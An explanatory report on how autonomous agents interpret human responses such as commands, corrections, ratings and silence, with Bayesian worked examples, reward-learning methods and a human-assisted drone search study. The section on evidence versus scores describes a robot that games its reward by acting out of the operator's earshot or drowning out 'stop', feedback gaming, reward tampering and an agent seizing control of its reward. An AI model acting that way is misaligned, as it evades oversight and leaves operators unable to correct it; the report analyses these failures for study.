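# How autonomous agents should take human responses into account when choosing their actions

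## What is a human response, and what can an agent do with it?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its actions based on what it observes, without a person picking each step. Warehouse robots, robotaxis, and language models that can run software tools are all agents. Most agents work on somebody's behalf. In this report, that person is the operator, and a response is anything the operator does that the agent can observe, such as an order, an answer to a question, a shove on a robot's arm, a rating out of five, or no reaction at all. A remote assistant who watches a robotaxi through its cameras counts as an operator, as does a programmer typing to a coding agent.

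The agent has to work out whether each human response should change what it does next. This is difficult because the same word can lead to quite different actions, depending on what kind of response the agent takes it to be.

### The vocabulary of decisions

Much of the research borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by trying things and seeing what follows. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe the standard model for an agent that cannot see everything it needs to know. Its parts are few:

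- The state, s, is how things stand in the world, including whatever the agent cannot see.
- An action, a, moves the world to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), so an action can fail.
- The reward, R(s, a), is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.
- An observation, o, reaches the agent after each action with probability O(s′, a, o). Observation is partial when o does not settle what s′ is.
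- The belief, b(s), is the probability that the agent gives to each possible state.
- The policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing: a = π(b).

A good policy makes the expected total of future rewards as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

An agent that works with people also does not directly observe the operator's objective, θ. The reward therefore becomes R(s, a; θ), and the agent's belief has to cover both s and θ. A human response is then another observation. The agent's human model, P(response | s, θ), is an assumption about how likely each response is, given the state of the world and what the operator wants.

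In this model, asking a question is an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because nearly every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, while one that keeps driving may learn that a corridor is a dead end when it crashes.

### Bayes' rule, with a loose shelf

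In an invented example, a warehouse robot is reaching for a box on a high shelf when the operator says "stop". The robot considers two hypotheses, that the shelf's bracket is loose or that it is sound. Before the operator spoke, the robot gave "loose" a probability of 10%. According to its human model, the operator says "stop" 80% of the time when a bracket is loose and 5% of the time when it is sound, since people also call out for other reasons.

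Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Statisticians call P(E | H) the likelihood of H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes this terminology as unfortunate. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, not the probability of the hypothesis. The numerator, P(E | H) × P(H), is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a loose bracket and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for a sound one. These add up to 0.125, which is P(E), the overall chance of hearing "stop". So the probability of a loose bracket is now 0.08 / 0.125, or 64%, up from 10%.

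The response changes the odds only through the ratio of the two likelihoods. "Stop" is sixteen times as likely with a loose bracket as with a sound one, so it raises the odds that the bracket is loose from 1:9 to 16:9. If the operator had been equally likely to say it either way, the belief would have stayed at 10%.

### Four ways to use the word "stop"

The simplest robot treats the word as a command, halting its arm and holding still until told otherwise. This is fast, and it works even if everything the robot believes about shelves is wrong. But the robot learns nothing, so tomorrow it reaches for the same shelf in the same way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that this wastes most of the information in the person's response. When someone switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should also infer that whatever it was about to do was very bad,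 and avoid it in future.

That inference treats the word as evidence. Given a 64% chance that the bracket is loose, the robot should probably back its arm away and point a camera at the bracket, or fetch the same item from another aisle. The word may also be evidence about the objective. If the camera shows that the bracket is firm, a better explanation is that the operator does not want this box moved at all, perhaps because a customer has cancelled the order. In that case, the robot should leave the box where it is and not fetch another copy.

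A robot that treats "stop" only as evidence may not halt, though. Suppose it had just inspected the bracket and put the chance of looseness at one in a thousand. The same "stop" raises that to about 1.6%, and if the robot cares only about the shelf, it might well keep reaching, whereas a robot that treats "stop" as a command would halt. A robot can do both by halting at once and revising its belief while it stands still, but a designer has to decide which use takes priority when they conflict.

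Now suppose the designer scores every "stop" as minus one point and has the robot maximise its points. The robot then chooses whichever action leads to the fewest "stops" from here on. It could avoid loose shelves, or it could wait until the operator has walked out of earshot and then reach for the loose shelf anyway, since both earn the same points.

Finally, the robot could have predicted the reaction before it moved. The calculation above already gives the probability of hearing "stop", P(E) = 0.125, or one in eight. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, splits every update of an agent's internal state into two steps, a prediction of what comes next and a revision once the observation arrives. People's reactions fit this scheme as well as any other observation does. A robot that expects an objection one time in eight might inspect the bracket first, or ask, so the predicted response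 changes its action before anybody has spoken. A points-maximising robot could also use the same prediction to find aisles where nobody is listening.

### What each kind of response can reveal

Jeon and colleagues suggest reading almost any response as a choice from a set of things the operator could have done. "Stop" is informative because the operator could have let the robot carry on, and a push on the arm is informative because the operator could have pushed it elsewhere or not at all. To interpret the choice quantitatively, the agent needs an assumption about how reliably people choose what is better for them. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so.

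| Response | In the warehouse | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "Bring me the blue box." | What the operator wants done now | Conditions too obvious to mention |
| Answer | "Yes, that shelf is safe." | A fact or preference that the agent lacked | Anything the agent did not ask |
| Demonstration | The operator lifts a box while the robot records | A whole way of doing the task | Which details matter and which are habit |
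| Correction | A push moves the arm to the left | In which direction the robot's plan was wrong | Whether the rest of the plan was right |
| Rating | Three out of five | How good a stretch of behaviour was | Which part earned the three |
| Approval | "Nice." | That the robot met or beat expectations | What the expectations were |
| Interruption | "Stop", or the emergency button | That halting is better than continuing | Why |
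| Silence | Nothing | That nothing seemed worth a remark | Whether anybody was watching |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* divides the field differently from the table above. It lists six types of feedback, including comparison, in which the person picks the better of two behaviours. The table counts comparison as an answer.

Descriptions, another type in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), attach a value to a feature of a situation instead of a whole run of behaviour. An example is "heavy boxes never go on the top shelf". *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts responses by intention. People may mean to evaluate, instruct or describe, and sometimes they don't intend to communicate anything, as when somebody grimaces at a robot or quietly tidies up after it. One utterance can also express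 more than one intention, as in "Stop, use the trolley", which is both an interruption and an order.

To understand an instruction, an agent needs to consider what the operator could have said instead, as well as the literal meaning of the words. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this literally, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. The kind of response an operator chooses is also informative. An operator who hits the emergency button has decided that a word or a gentle push would not be enough.

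Ratings and approval are hard to interpret because people judge an action against what they expected. An operator may praise a new robot's first clean grasp and say nothing about the hundredth, though the two are identical. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two methods of using approval. TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted human approval. COACH treats approval as an advantage, meaning how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. Under COACH, the operator's silence about the hundredth grasp doesn't mean that the grasp got worse.

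An agent should weigh a volunteered rating differently from one it requested because, as Metz and colleagues point out, people who volunteer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down tend to do so when they feel strongly. An agent can also take silence as evidence of agreement, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the operator was paying attention. In the warehouse, silence from an operator who is certainly watching lowers the agent's estimate of the chance of a loose bracket from 10% to 2.3%. The estimate falls only to 6.4% if there is an even chance that the operator is watching, and it stays at 10% if the operator has gone to lunch.

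### Why evidence and scores pull apart

If the robot runs a noisy suction pump, its microphone picks up no voices, so it hears no "stop" whether the bracket is loose or sound. Silence is then certain under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 10%. Running the pump therefore loses information the robot may need about the shelf. But if the robot loses a point for each "stop" it hears, it has an incentive to run the pump anyway.

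A barometer works the same way. In an example from the philosopher Woodward (2007), air pressure causes both the barometer's reading and the storm. Turning the needle to "fair" by hand changes the reading but does not prevent the storm, and anyone who knows the needle was moved stops consulting the barometer. Human responses are useful as evidence because the shelf, or the operator's wishes, caused them. Responses that the agent manufactures are no longer useful as evidence, but an agent scored on responses still gets the same score for them.

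Before it reaches, the robot expects a 12.5% chance that its estimate will rise to 64% and an 87.5% chance that it will fall to 2.3%. The average is 10%, the estimate it started with. An agent that updates correctly therefore can't expect new evidence to lower its estimate on average, so it can only plan to learn more or to fix the bracket.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formalises the contrast by separating the reward that an agent observes from the reward that people intended. An agent that maximises observed reward may have reason to tamper with whatever produces it. An agent that maximises the intended reward, and uses people's responses only to learn what that reward is, has reason to influence those responses only to make them more informative about it.

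That result assumes that responses affect the world only through the agent's own later actions, that they carry no information about how the world works, and that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on them. The warehouse example violates the second assumption, because "stop" can carry information about the shelf. This seems fairly harmless, since it only gives the robot another reason to seek informative responses. Violating the first is worse, because if "stop" also halts a forklift in the robot's way, the robot has a reason to provoke that response.

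*REALab* (2020) explains that the usual reinforcement learning set-up assumes the observed reward always matches the true one, whatever the agent does. That assumption fails with a human operator, whom the agent can learn to exploit. One form of this is feedback gaming, which is behaviour that raises the rating without serving the person who gives it.

Calling a response "evidence" does not by itself remove the danger. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards people send. The agent may conclude that the state of the world pleased them, or that sending the reward did, and no observation can rule out the second hypothesis. If the second is right, the agent does its job well by seizing control of the reward. The third assumption of Everitt and colleagues excludes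 this hypothesis by construction, so the disagreement is largely about whether designers can make such an assumption hold in a capable agent.

Seeking evidence can cause its own problems. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent motivated to learn a person's preferences might interrogate that person by force. Responses can also lead the agent to a false belief, either because the operator is mistaken, inattentive or lying, or because the agent's model of the human is wrong. An accurate model is especially important when the agent itself has interfered with the responses. If the robot's model doesn't account for the pump, the robot will assume the operator is silent and lower its estimated probability of a loose bracket to 2.3%, even though the operator is still shouting.

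## How does an agent infer what someone wants from their responses?

The warehouse robot started with preset percentages for how often its operator says "stop". Nobody can write down such figures for every push, remark and frown, so researchers usually derive them from noisy rationality, the assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them. An agent can use that assumption to infer what a person probably wants from what they did.

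### A push away from the laptop

A robot arm is carrying a mug across a desk, and its path leads over an open laptop. The robot doesn't know whether its operator wants speed or care, so it gives each a probability of 50%. The operator then pushes the arm away from the laptop. The robot works out what to do in four steps:

1. It lists the possible objectives. Here θ is either "care" or "speed".
2. It calculates how likely the push was under each.
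3. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule.
4. It chooses the action with the highest value on average, weighting each objective by its new probability.

The second step turns noisy rationality into a formula. If a person with objective θ gets value V(c; θ) from option c, the probability of choosing c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β × V(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β × V(c′; θ))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that the person had, including c itself. The reliability parameter β sets how dependable the choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option.

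Suppose the push is worth 2 to an operator who wants care and −1 to one who wants speed, while not pushing is worth 0 to both. At β = 1, the operator pushes with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, under "care", and e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1), or 27%, under "speed". If the agent starts from even odds and sees a push, its belief in "care" rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), about 77%. At β = 0.2 the two likelihoods are 60% and 45%, so the same push raises the belief to only about 57%. If the operator could have pushed but didn't, the agent's belief in "care" would instead fall to 14% at β = 1.

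For the fourth step, suppose there is a vase further along the route. Giving it a wide berth is worth 1 more than going straight past it under "care", and 2 less under "speed". If the robot's belief in "care" is 77%, the wide berth is worth about 0.3 more on average, so the robot takes it. If its belief is 57%, the wide berth is worth about 0.3 less, so the robot goes straight. The robot acts differently because the designer assumed a different value of β, even though the operator did the same thing in both cases.

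More evidence can make up for a low β. If the pushes are independent given the objective, the robot multiplies their likelihoods. Three pushes at β = 0.2 raise its belief in "care" to 70%, just above the two-thirds at which the wide berth becomes worthwhile. But three pushes from one startled movement aren't independent, and a robot that counts them separately will become too confident.

β also has no meaning apart from the units of value, because doubling every V has the same effect as doubling β. Jeon and colleagues give one justification for the formula. Suppose all we assume about people is that their choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε on average. The probability distribution that adds the least further assumption is then the one above, and a larger shortfall ε means a smaller β. That makes it a reasonable default, though it doesn't show that real people's mistakes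 follow this pattern, and a wrong human model can mislead the agent badly.

### The options that the operator turned down

The inference depends on what else the operator could have done, because the denominator sums over those options. Jeon and colleagues call their approach reward-rational implicit choice. The choice is implicit because people rarely see a list of options and are often not trying to tell the robot anything. To interpret a new kind of response, a designer needs to specify the set of options and translate each one into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because the robot can assign a value to a path through the room, but not to a button press or a sentence.

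| Response | Options the operator chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the operator could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the operator could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Standing still from now on, or finishing the planned path |
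| Instruction | Every instruction that fits the task | An average over the paths consistent with the words |

If the operator switches off a robot arm while it is carrying a mug over a laptop, the robot should infer that the operator probably prefers stopping there to continuing along the planned path. The robot learns little about which other path would have been best, since the operator could only use the button to stop the arm, not to choose another path.

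A comparison can convey at most one bit of information, because the person chooses between only two options. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) note that learning an objective from comparisons alone therefore often takes thousands of questions. A demonstration gives the robot more information, because the operator has chosen one path over all the others. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best to request early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

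The robot has to guess an implicit option set, and it can guess wrong. If the operator was too far away to reach the arm, not pushing was the only option and had probability 1 under both objectives, so the robot's belief in "care" should have stayed at 50%. A robot that wrongly assumed the operator could reach the arm would have lowered that belief to 14%.

The same method applies to some things that hardly look like responses. An engineer who writes a reward function chooses it from the ones they might have written, judging it by how the robot behaves in the training environments. The robot should therefore trust the reward function in those environments and be less sure of it elsewhere. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. If a carpet between two doors shows no sign of being walked on, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should probably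 do so too.

### From a push to a new path

Real objectives are rarely a choice between two labels. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017), the standard treatment of physical corrections, defines θ as a list of weights, one for each feature of a path, such as the mug's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. The value of a path ξ is θ · Φ(ξ), the weighted sum of each feature's total along the path.

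Most earlier controllers treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way while the person pushed and then returned to its original path, so the person had to keep pushing until the task was over. Bajcsy and colleagues instead have the robot work out what path the person seems to want. It bends its planned path, ξ_R, in the direction of the push to get a new path, ξ_H, and then updates its weights:

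new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If the bent path keeps the mug further from the laptop, the robot increases the weight on that distance and replans the rest of the route with the new weights. The constant α controls how much each push changes them.

This rule follows from noisy rationality after some approximations that make it fast enough to run during the task. The robot keeps a single best estimate of θ, not a probability for every possible value, so it has no measure of how sure it is and never acts just to find out more. The formula above has no β because the paper's human model leaves it out. With β included, the step size would be αβ, so a less reliable operator would move the weights less.

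Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who had to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it lifted the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Participants used significantly less force and spent less time correcting the learning arm than an arm that returned to its old path, and the learning arm performed the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find it any easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

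The experiment made the inference easier than it would be in a home. The researchers chose the true objectives and showed them to the participants, and the robot's model had only two features, speed and the one that mattered for the task. With more features, a push away from a laptop may also move the mug away from the operator and lower it towards the table, and the update then changes the weights on all three features. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to reduce this unintended learning from imprecise pushes. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), robots learned less from corrections that fit none of their candidate objectives.

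### Adding a few words

People often say something while they push. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats the words as a second, noisy observation of θ. A language model takes the remark, a description of the scene, and a description of how the push changed the path. It identifies which features the remark is about, estimates how much each weight should change, and gives a confidence for each estimate.

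A confident estimate counts for more, and the robot holds the weights of unmentioned features nearly fixed. If the uncertainties are Gaussian, the most probable change in a feature's weight is

(ΔΦ + μ/s²) / (1/v + 1/s²)

Here ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, μ is the change in weight inferred from the words, s² is the uncertainty of that estimate, and v is how freely the weight can change. In a hypothetical example, a push moves the mug one unit further from both the laptop and the operator. From the push alone, with v = 1, both weights rise by 1. The operator then adds "stay away from the laptop". If the language model estimates a change of 2 with s² = 0.5, the laptop weight rises by about 1.7 in total. The words don't mention the operator, so v for distance from the operator might drop to 0.05, in which case that weight rises by only 0.05.

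A vague remark has less effect than a specific one. If someone shouts "Stay away!" while steering a car past a cone and a puddle, the language model may mark both as relevant and suggest a cautious change, so the agent relies more on how the person turns the wheel. If they shout "Stay away from cones", the model can mark only the cone and suggest a large change. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, Abi Nader and colleagues used this method to cut the error in the learned objective by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone or combining them with language by simpler rules.

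Demonstrations can clarify words in a similar way. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model an ambiguous instruction, such as "Stay away", along with a demonstration and the shortest path between its start and end points. Since the person could have taken the shortest path, any detour suggests what they were avoiding. The system recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time in tests on six simple preferences about a table, a laptop and a person. It could give several interpretations and was scored as correct if any of them was right, but it gave only 1.12 on average.

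Roughly a quarter of the interpretations were therefore wrong, so the damage a wrong one can do matters. One option is to delete from the robot's input everything the language model calls irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues found that this worked badly when the language model made mistakes, because the robot could no longer learn from a deleted feature that mattered. Their own method keeps those features but penalises the learned reward for changing when an apparently irrelevant feature changes. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that used the words without any such filtering.

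### When nobody can list the objectives

All of this assumes that the robot can first list what the operator might want. A cook who says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil could be making any one of many dishes. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the list. The model proposes plausible dishes, scores each against what the person has said and done, and revises the list after every action. For example, it removes rice dishes when the person adds pasta to the pot. In cooking tasks, most of them simulated, this method made fewer mistakes than using only words or only actions.

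A language model can also supply the likelihoods. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model proposes hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimates, in a separate query for each, how likely the person's action would be if that hypothesis were true. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) divides the work the same way for building tasks in which each partner sees the target from a different side. For every target the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what they did. The language model's general knowledge of how people behave replaces the explicit option set and β.

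Running these queries for every hypothesis after every action is slow. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output a few likely goals and their probabilities without the explicit calculation. But designers then have no separate likelihoods to inspect when the answer looks wrong.

### What does "good" mean?

Researchers have interpreted praise and blame in at least three ways. Suppose the robot arm has just gone around the laptop and the operator says "good". Next time, the arm can take the detour again or go directly over the laptop.

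*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, in which a robot chooses the action it predicts its operator will praise most. TAMER assumes the operator has already considered the long-term effects, so the robot doesn't plan ahead. The robot also ignores silence, since the operator may have stopped watching. Suppose the operator praised the first detours around the laptop heavily, so the robot predicts 3 for a detour. It predicts 2.5 for the direct route, because the operator praised direct routes across empty desks. The operator then responds to another detour with a single mild "good", which counts as 1. If the robot moves its prediction halfway towards 1, its prediction for the detour falls to 2, and next time it goes over the laptop.

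Policy shaping treats "good" as a vote that the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each vote is correct with probability C. If an action has Δ more votes for it than against it, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The robot multiplies this feedback policy, π_F, by its own estimate of which action is best, π_R, so that π ∝ π_R × π_F. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that, from its own experience, the robot gives the faster, direct route a probability of 80% and the detour 20%. With C = 0.8, one "good" for the detour gives it a probability of 80% in the feedback policy. Combining the two policies, the robot takes the detour half the time. After a second "good", it takes the detour 80% of the time.

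Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher and 1 is the best possible score, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when the teacher was always right, while converting the votes into extra reward scored 0.54. Policy shaping still beat learning alone when only 55% of the votes were correct, but it was given C, which a robot with a human teacher would have to estimate.

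*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents the third reading, COACH, which takes praise as an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected future reward from the robot's usual behaviour in that state. Even mild praise makes the detour more likely. With one common form of policy and a step size of 1, a "good" worth 1 would raise its probability from 50% to about 62%. If the operator later wants a wider detour and calls the same path "bad", the criticism doesn't contradict the earlier praise, because the robot's usual behaviour has improved. In policy shaping, the "bad" would cancel one of the earlier votes.

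To study how people give feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog that had previously behaved badly, acceptably or well. In the last round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the dog's first step an average of 9.8 if it had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. The feedback therefore depended on earlier behaviour, but it didn't match the advantage exactly, because a dog that had already behaved acceptably should have scored about zero.

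The same researchers reproduced TAMER's problem on a wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. COACH avoids this failure by design. It learned all five behaviours they tried in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

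None of the three can take for granted which action the praise refers to. People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and this robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a "good" arrived. MacGlashan and colleagues handled this by applying each response to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that.

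### Signals that people give without rating anything

Users of language models rarely rate an answer, but they often correct it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to learn from people's edits to a model's text. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) studies how to learn from the user's next message. In one example, a user wants only a YES or NO on whether water is wet, and complains when the model answers with a full sentence. The method compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer before and after seeing the complaint. It reinforces words that the complaint makes more likely and discourages those that it makes less likely, so the model can learn which part of the answer was wrong. A thumbs-down would not provide that information.

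*UPSHIFT* (2026) makes explicit the underlying assumption that when a user gives feedback, the next response should on average satisfy them more than the last one did. Like COACH, it treats feedback as relative to what the system has just done. The assumption holds only on average because the model may misunderstand, the user's goals may change, or a follow-up may just be the next step of the task. For example, "Now make it shorter" could be a complaint about length or a request for a second version to use elsewhere.

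Some signals are not deliberate responses. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a sensor that tracks blood flow in the brain, so a person can influence a robot's learning without speaking or moving. Earlier systems read facial expressions, or the electrical signals the brain produces when a person notices an error, and many used these readings as a reward. Noisy rationality is a poor fit for such signals, because nobody chooses a change in blood flow from a set of options. A designer has to measure how often the signal appears when the robot makes a mistake and how often it appears when the robot doesn't, which gives a pair of likelihoods like those for the loose bracket.

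## How is a person's answer combined with sensor readings?

When an operator reports a fact, such as whether a bracket is loose or a road is closed, the agent often has sensor readings relevant to it. A common way to combine the two is to treat the operator as another sensor that can observe places the agent can't, has some error rate and sometimes returns no reading.

### One rule for two sources

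Call the agent's own reading o_r and the person's answer o_h. The agent's belief after receiving both is

P(s | o_r, o_h) ∝ P(s) × P(o_r | s) × P(o_h | s)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The whole calculation is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule once for each source, in either order.

In the warehouse, the operator's "stop" raised the odds of a loose bracket from 1:9 to 16:9. Suppose the robot also has a camera whose software reports a crack 70% of the time when a bracket is loose and 10% of the time when it is sound. A crack report multiplies the odds by 7, which on its own would raise the probability of a loose bracket from 10% to 44%. Together with "stop", it raises the odds to 112:9, or a probability of 93%.

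The rule assumes that the reading and the answer are independent given the state. If the bracket is sound, a false alarm from the camera must not make one from the operator more likely. That is reasonable when the operator is standing beside the shelf, but not when the operator is in an office watching the robot's camera feed. A cobweb that looks like a crack on the screen can cause false alarms from both the software and the operator, and the robot then wrongly treats the two as independent evidence of a crack.

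To avoid this double counting, the agent should replace the last factor with P(o_h | s, o_r), the probability of the answer given both the state and the reading. Suppose the operator says "stop" exactly when the software reports a crack. Once the robot has the crack report, "stop" is certain whether the bracket is loose or sound, so the belief should stay at 44%. The simpler rule would raise it to 93%.

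Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. A person looking at the same picture as the robot may recognise a cobweb that the software can't, so their opinion is still useful, but they can't see past a box that blocks the lens. The robot should treat their answer as a better interpretation of the same picture, not as a second observation of the shelf.

### A drone that asks for directions

In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) built the fusion rule into a simulated drone that searches for a moving target with a person's help. The target travels at about 20 metres per second on roads and about 5 in open country. The drone averages 15, so it can't simply chase the target along a road and has to work out where it is likely to be. The drone sees only a narrow cone in front of it, and captures the target by getting within 75 metres with the target in view. The person watches surveillance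 cameras elsewhere in the area and can say things like "The target is north of the lake".

The drone needs a likelihood for that sentence at every position the target might occupy. HARPS gets it from a softmax model, which gives each label a score that depends on the position x and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(label j | x) = exp(w_j · x + b_j) / Σ exp(w_h · x + b_h)

The sum runs over every label h. The parameters w and b set where each label applies and how sharp the boundaries between labels are. The formula has the same structure as noisy rationality, except that the score measures how well a word fits a place instead of how much a person values an option.

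In an invented example, let x be the distance north of the lake's centre in hundreds of metres. "North" scores 2x − 2, "near" scores 0 and "south" scores −2x − 2. If the target is 100 metres north of the centre, the operator is equally likely to call it "near" or "north". The probability of "north" rises to 88% at 200 metres and 98% at 300 metres. Hearing "north" therefore shifts the drone's belief northwards without setting a sharp boundary between "near" and "north".

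People also make mistakes, which HARPS represents with an accuracy η. The formula printed in the paper gives probabilities that don't add up to one. A version that does is

P(answer j | s) = η × q_j(s) + (1 − η) × (1 − q_j(s)) / (H − 1)

where q_j(s) is the probability that a faultless operator would give answer j, and H is the number of possible answers. The operator gives the intended answer with probability η and otherwise picks evenly among the rest.

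Suppose the target is equally likely to be 200 metres north or 200 metres south of the lake, and the drone asks whether it is north. If η is 0.9, a "yes" raises the drone's belief in "north" from 50% to 89%. If η is 0.5, the answer to a yes-or-no question gives no information, so the belief stays at 50%. If η is 0.3, a "yes" lowers the belief to 33%, because a "yes" from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for "south".

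Spreading the errors evenly is crude, as Burks and colleagues acknowledge, because people confuse "east" with "northeast" more often than with "west". The model also assumes that mistakes are independent, so if an operator misreads the map and gives the same answer three times, the drone will become too confident, just as it would after three pushes from one startled movement.

The operator may also not answer. HARPS assumes that the operator answers with a fixed probability ξ, the operator's availability, which doesn't depend on where the target is. A missing answer therefore leaves the belief unchanged. This may throw away some information. An operator who can't find the target on any screen is probably more likely to skip the question, and if so, silence is weak evidence that the target is out of the cameras' sight.

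### Adding words to the map

At the start of the search, the drone has only a rough map and no shared names for places. The operator can add a place by drawing around it on the map and typing a label such as "Pond". In one example, the outline had 661 points. The software found the smallest convex shape around them, which had 21 corners, then repeatedly removed the corner that bent the outline least until four were left. It used those four corners to build a softmax model with the labels "near", "north", "south", "east" and "west".

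Each sketch adds vocabulary and questions. Once the operator has drawn a pond, for example, the drone can ask whether the target is north of it. The operator can also mark how terrain affects movement. But the drone assumes each sketch is correct and doesn't model the possibility that the operator drew the pond in the wrong place.

At every step, the drone chooses a movement and a question together, with the option of asking nothing. Capturing the target earns a reward of 100, and each question subtracts 1. If later rewards were not discounted, a question would be worth asking if it raised the chance of capture by more than one percentage point. The drone can ask while it flies, so asking doesn't delay it.

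No computer can solve such a problem exactly at this scale. Instead, the planner draws possible target positions from the drone's belief, simulates the results of different choices, and favors those that do best on average. It makes a new plan from the current model at each step, so it can use a new sketch immediately. During each leg of the flight, it also prepares a plan for each reading the camera might return, spending more time on the more likely readings. In 100 simulated trials, this approach had a capture rate of 85%, compared with 76% for a planner that didn't anticipate the reading.

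### Simulated operators and real ones

Burks and colleagues first tested the drone with simulated operators who answered 90% of the questions and were accurate 90% of the time. The drone captured the target within the ten-minute limit in 82% of 250 trials, compared with 63% without an operator.

Further tests varied the operator's true accuracy and the accuracy that the drone assumed. True accuracy affected the drone's performance, while the assumed accuracy had no clear effect on its own. The drone did slightly better when it underestimated the operator's accuracy than when it overestimated it. It did best with about one new sketch a minute. With fewer sketches, the operator had too few places to refer to, and with more, the planner had too many questions to consider.

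The researchers recruited 36 people from the University of Colorado Boulder and the surrounding community for the study with real operators. Two were professional drone operators, three worked in search and rescue, and some had no experience with drones or aviation. Each person helped the drone in three searches of up to 15 minutes, using seven camera views. In one search they could only answer its questions, in another they could only volunteer information, and in the third they could do both.

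On its own, the drone captured the target in 47.5% of 40 runs. The rate was 77.8% when people answered questions, 88.9% when they volunteered information and 97.2% when they did both. All three improvements over the lone drone were statistically significant, but the researchers report no significance test comparing the kinds of help with each other, and volunteering led to just four more captures than answering, out of 36 runs each. Help made no significant difference to how long successful searches took.

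Questions alone may have produced a weaker result partly because people often missed them. Participants answered 57% of the questions on average, and some said it was hard to notice that the drone had asked anything. However, the number of questions they answered was not clearly related to success. More accurate participants tended to capture the target sooner, although accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation in their average times.

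Some participants used their reports to steer the drone. One kept seeing it drift towards a town with a dense road network, and knowingly gave it false information to draw it away. This worked, and a later, truthful report led to a capture. A truthful "not in the town" would have helped just as much as the false report. HARPS treats every statement as a report about the target, so people who wanted to give an order had to phrase it as one. Participants who did badly had often tried to direct the drone to particular places, and several were frustrated that it seemed to ignore them. The drone sometimes flew elsewhere to cut off an escape route.

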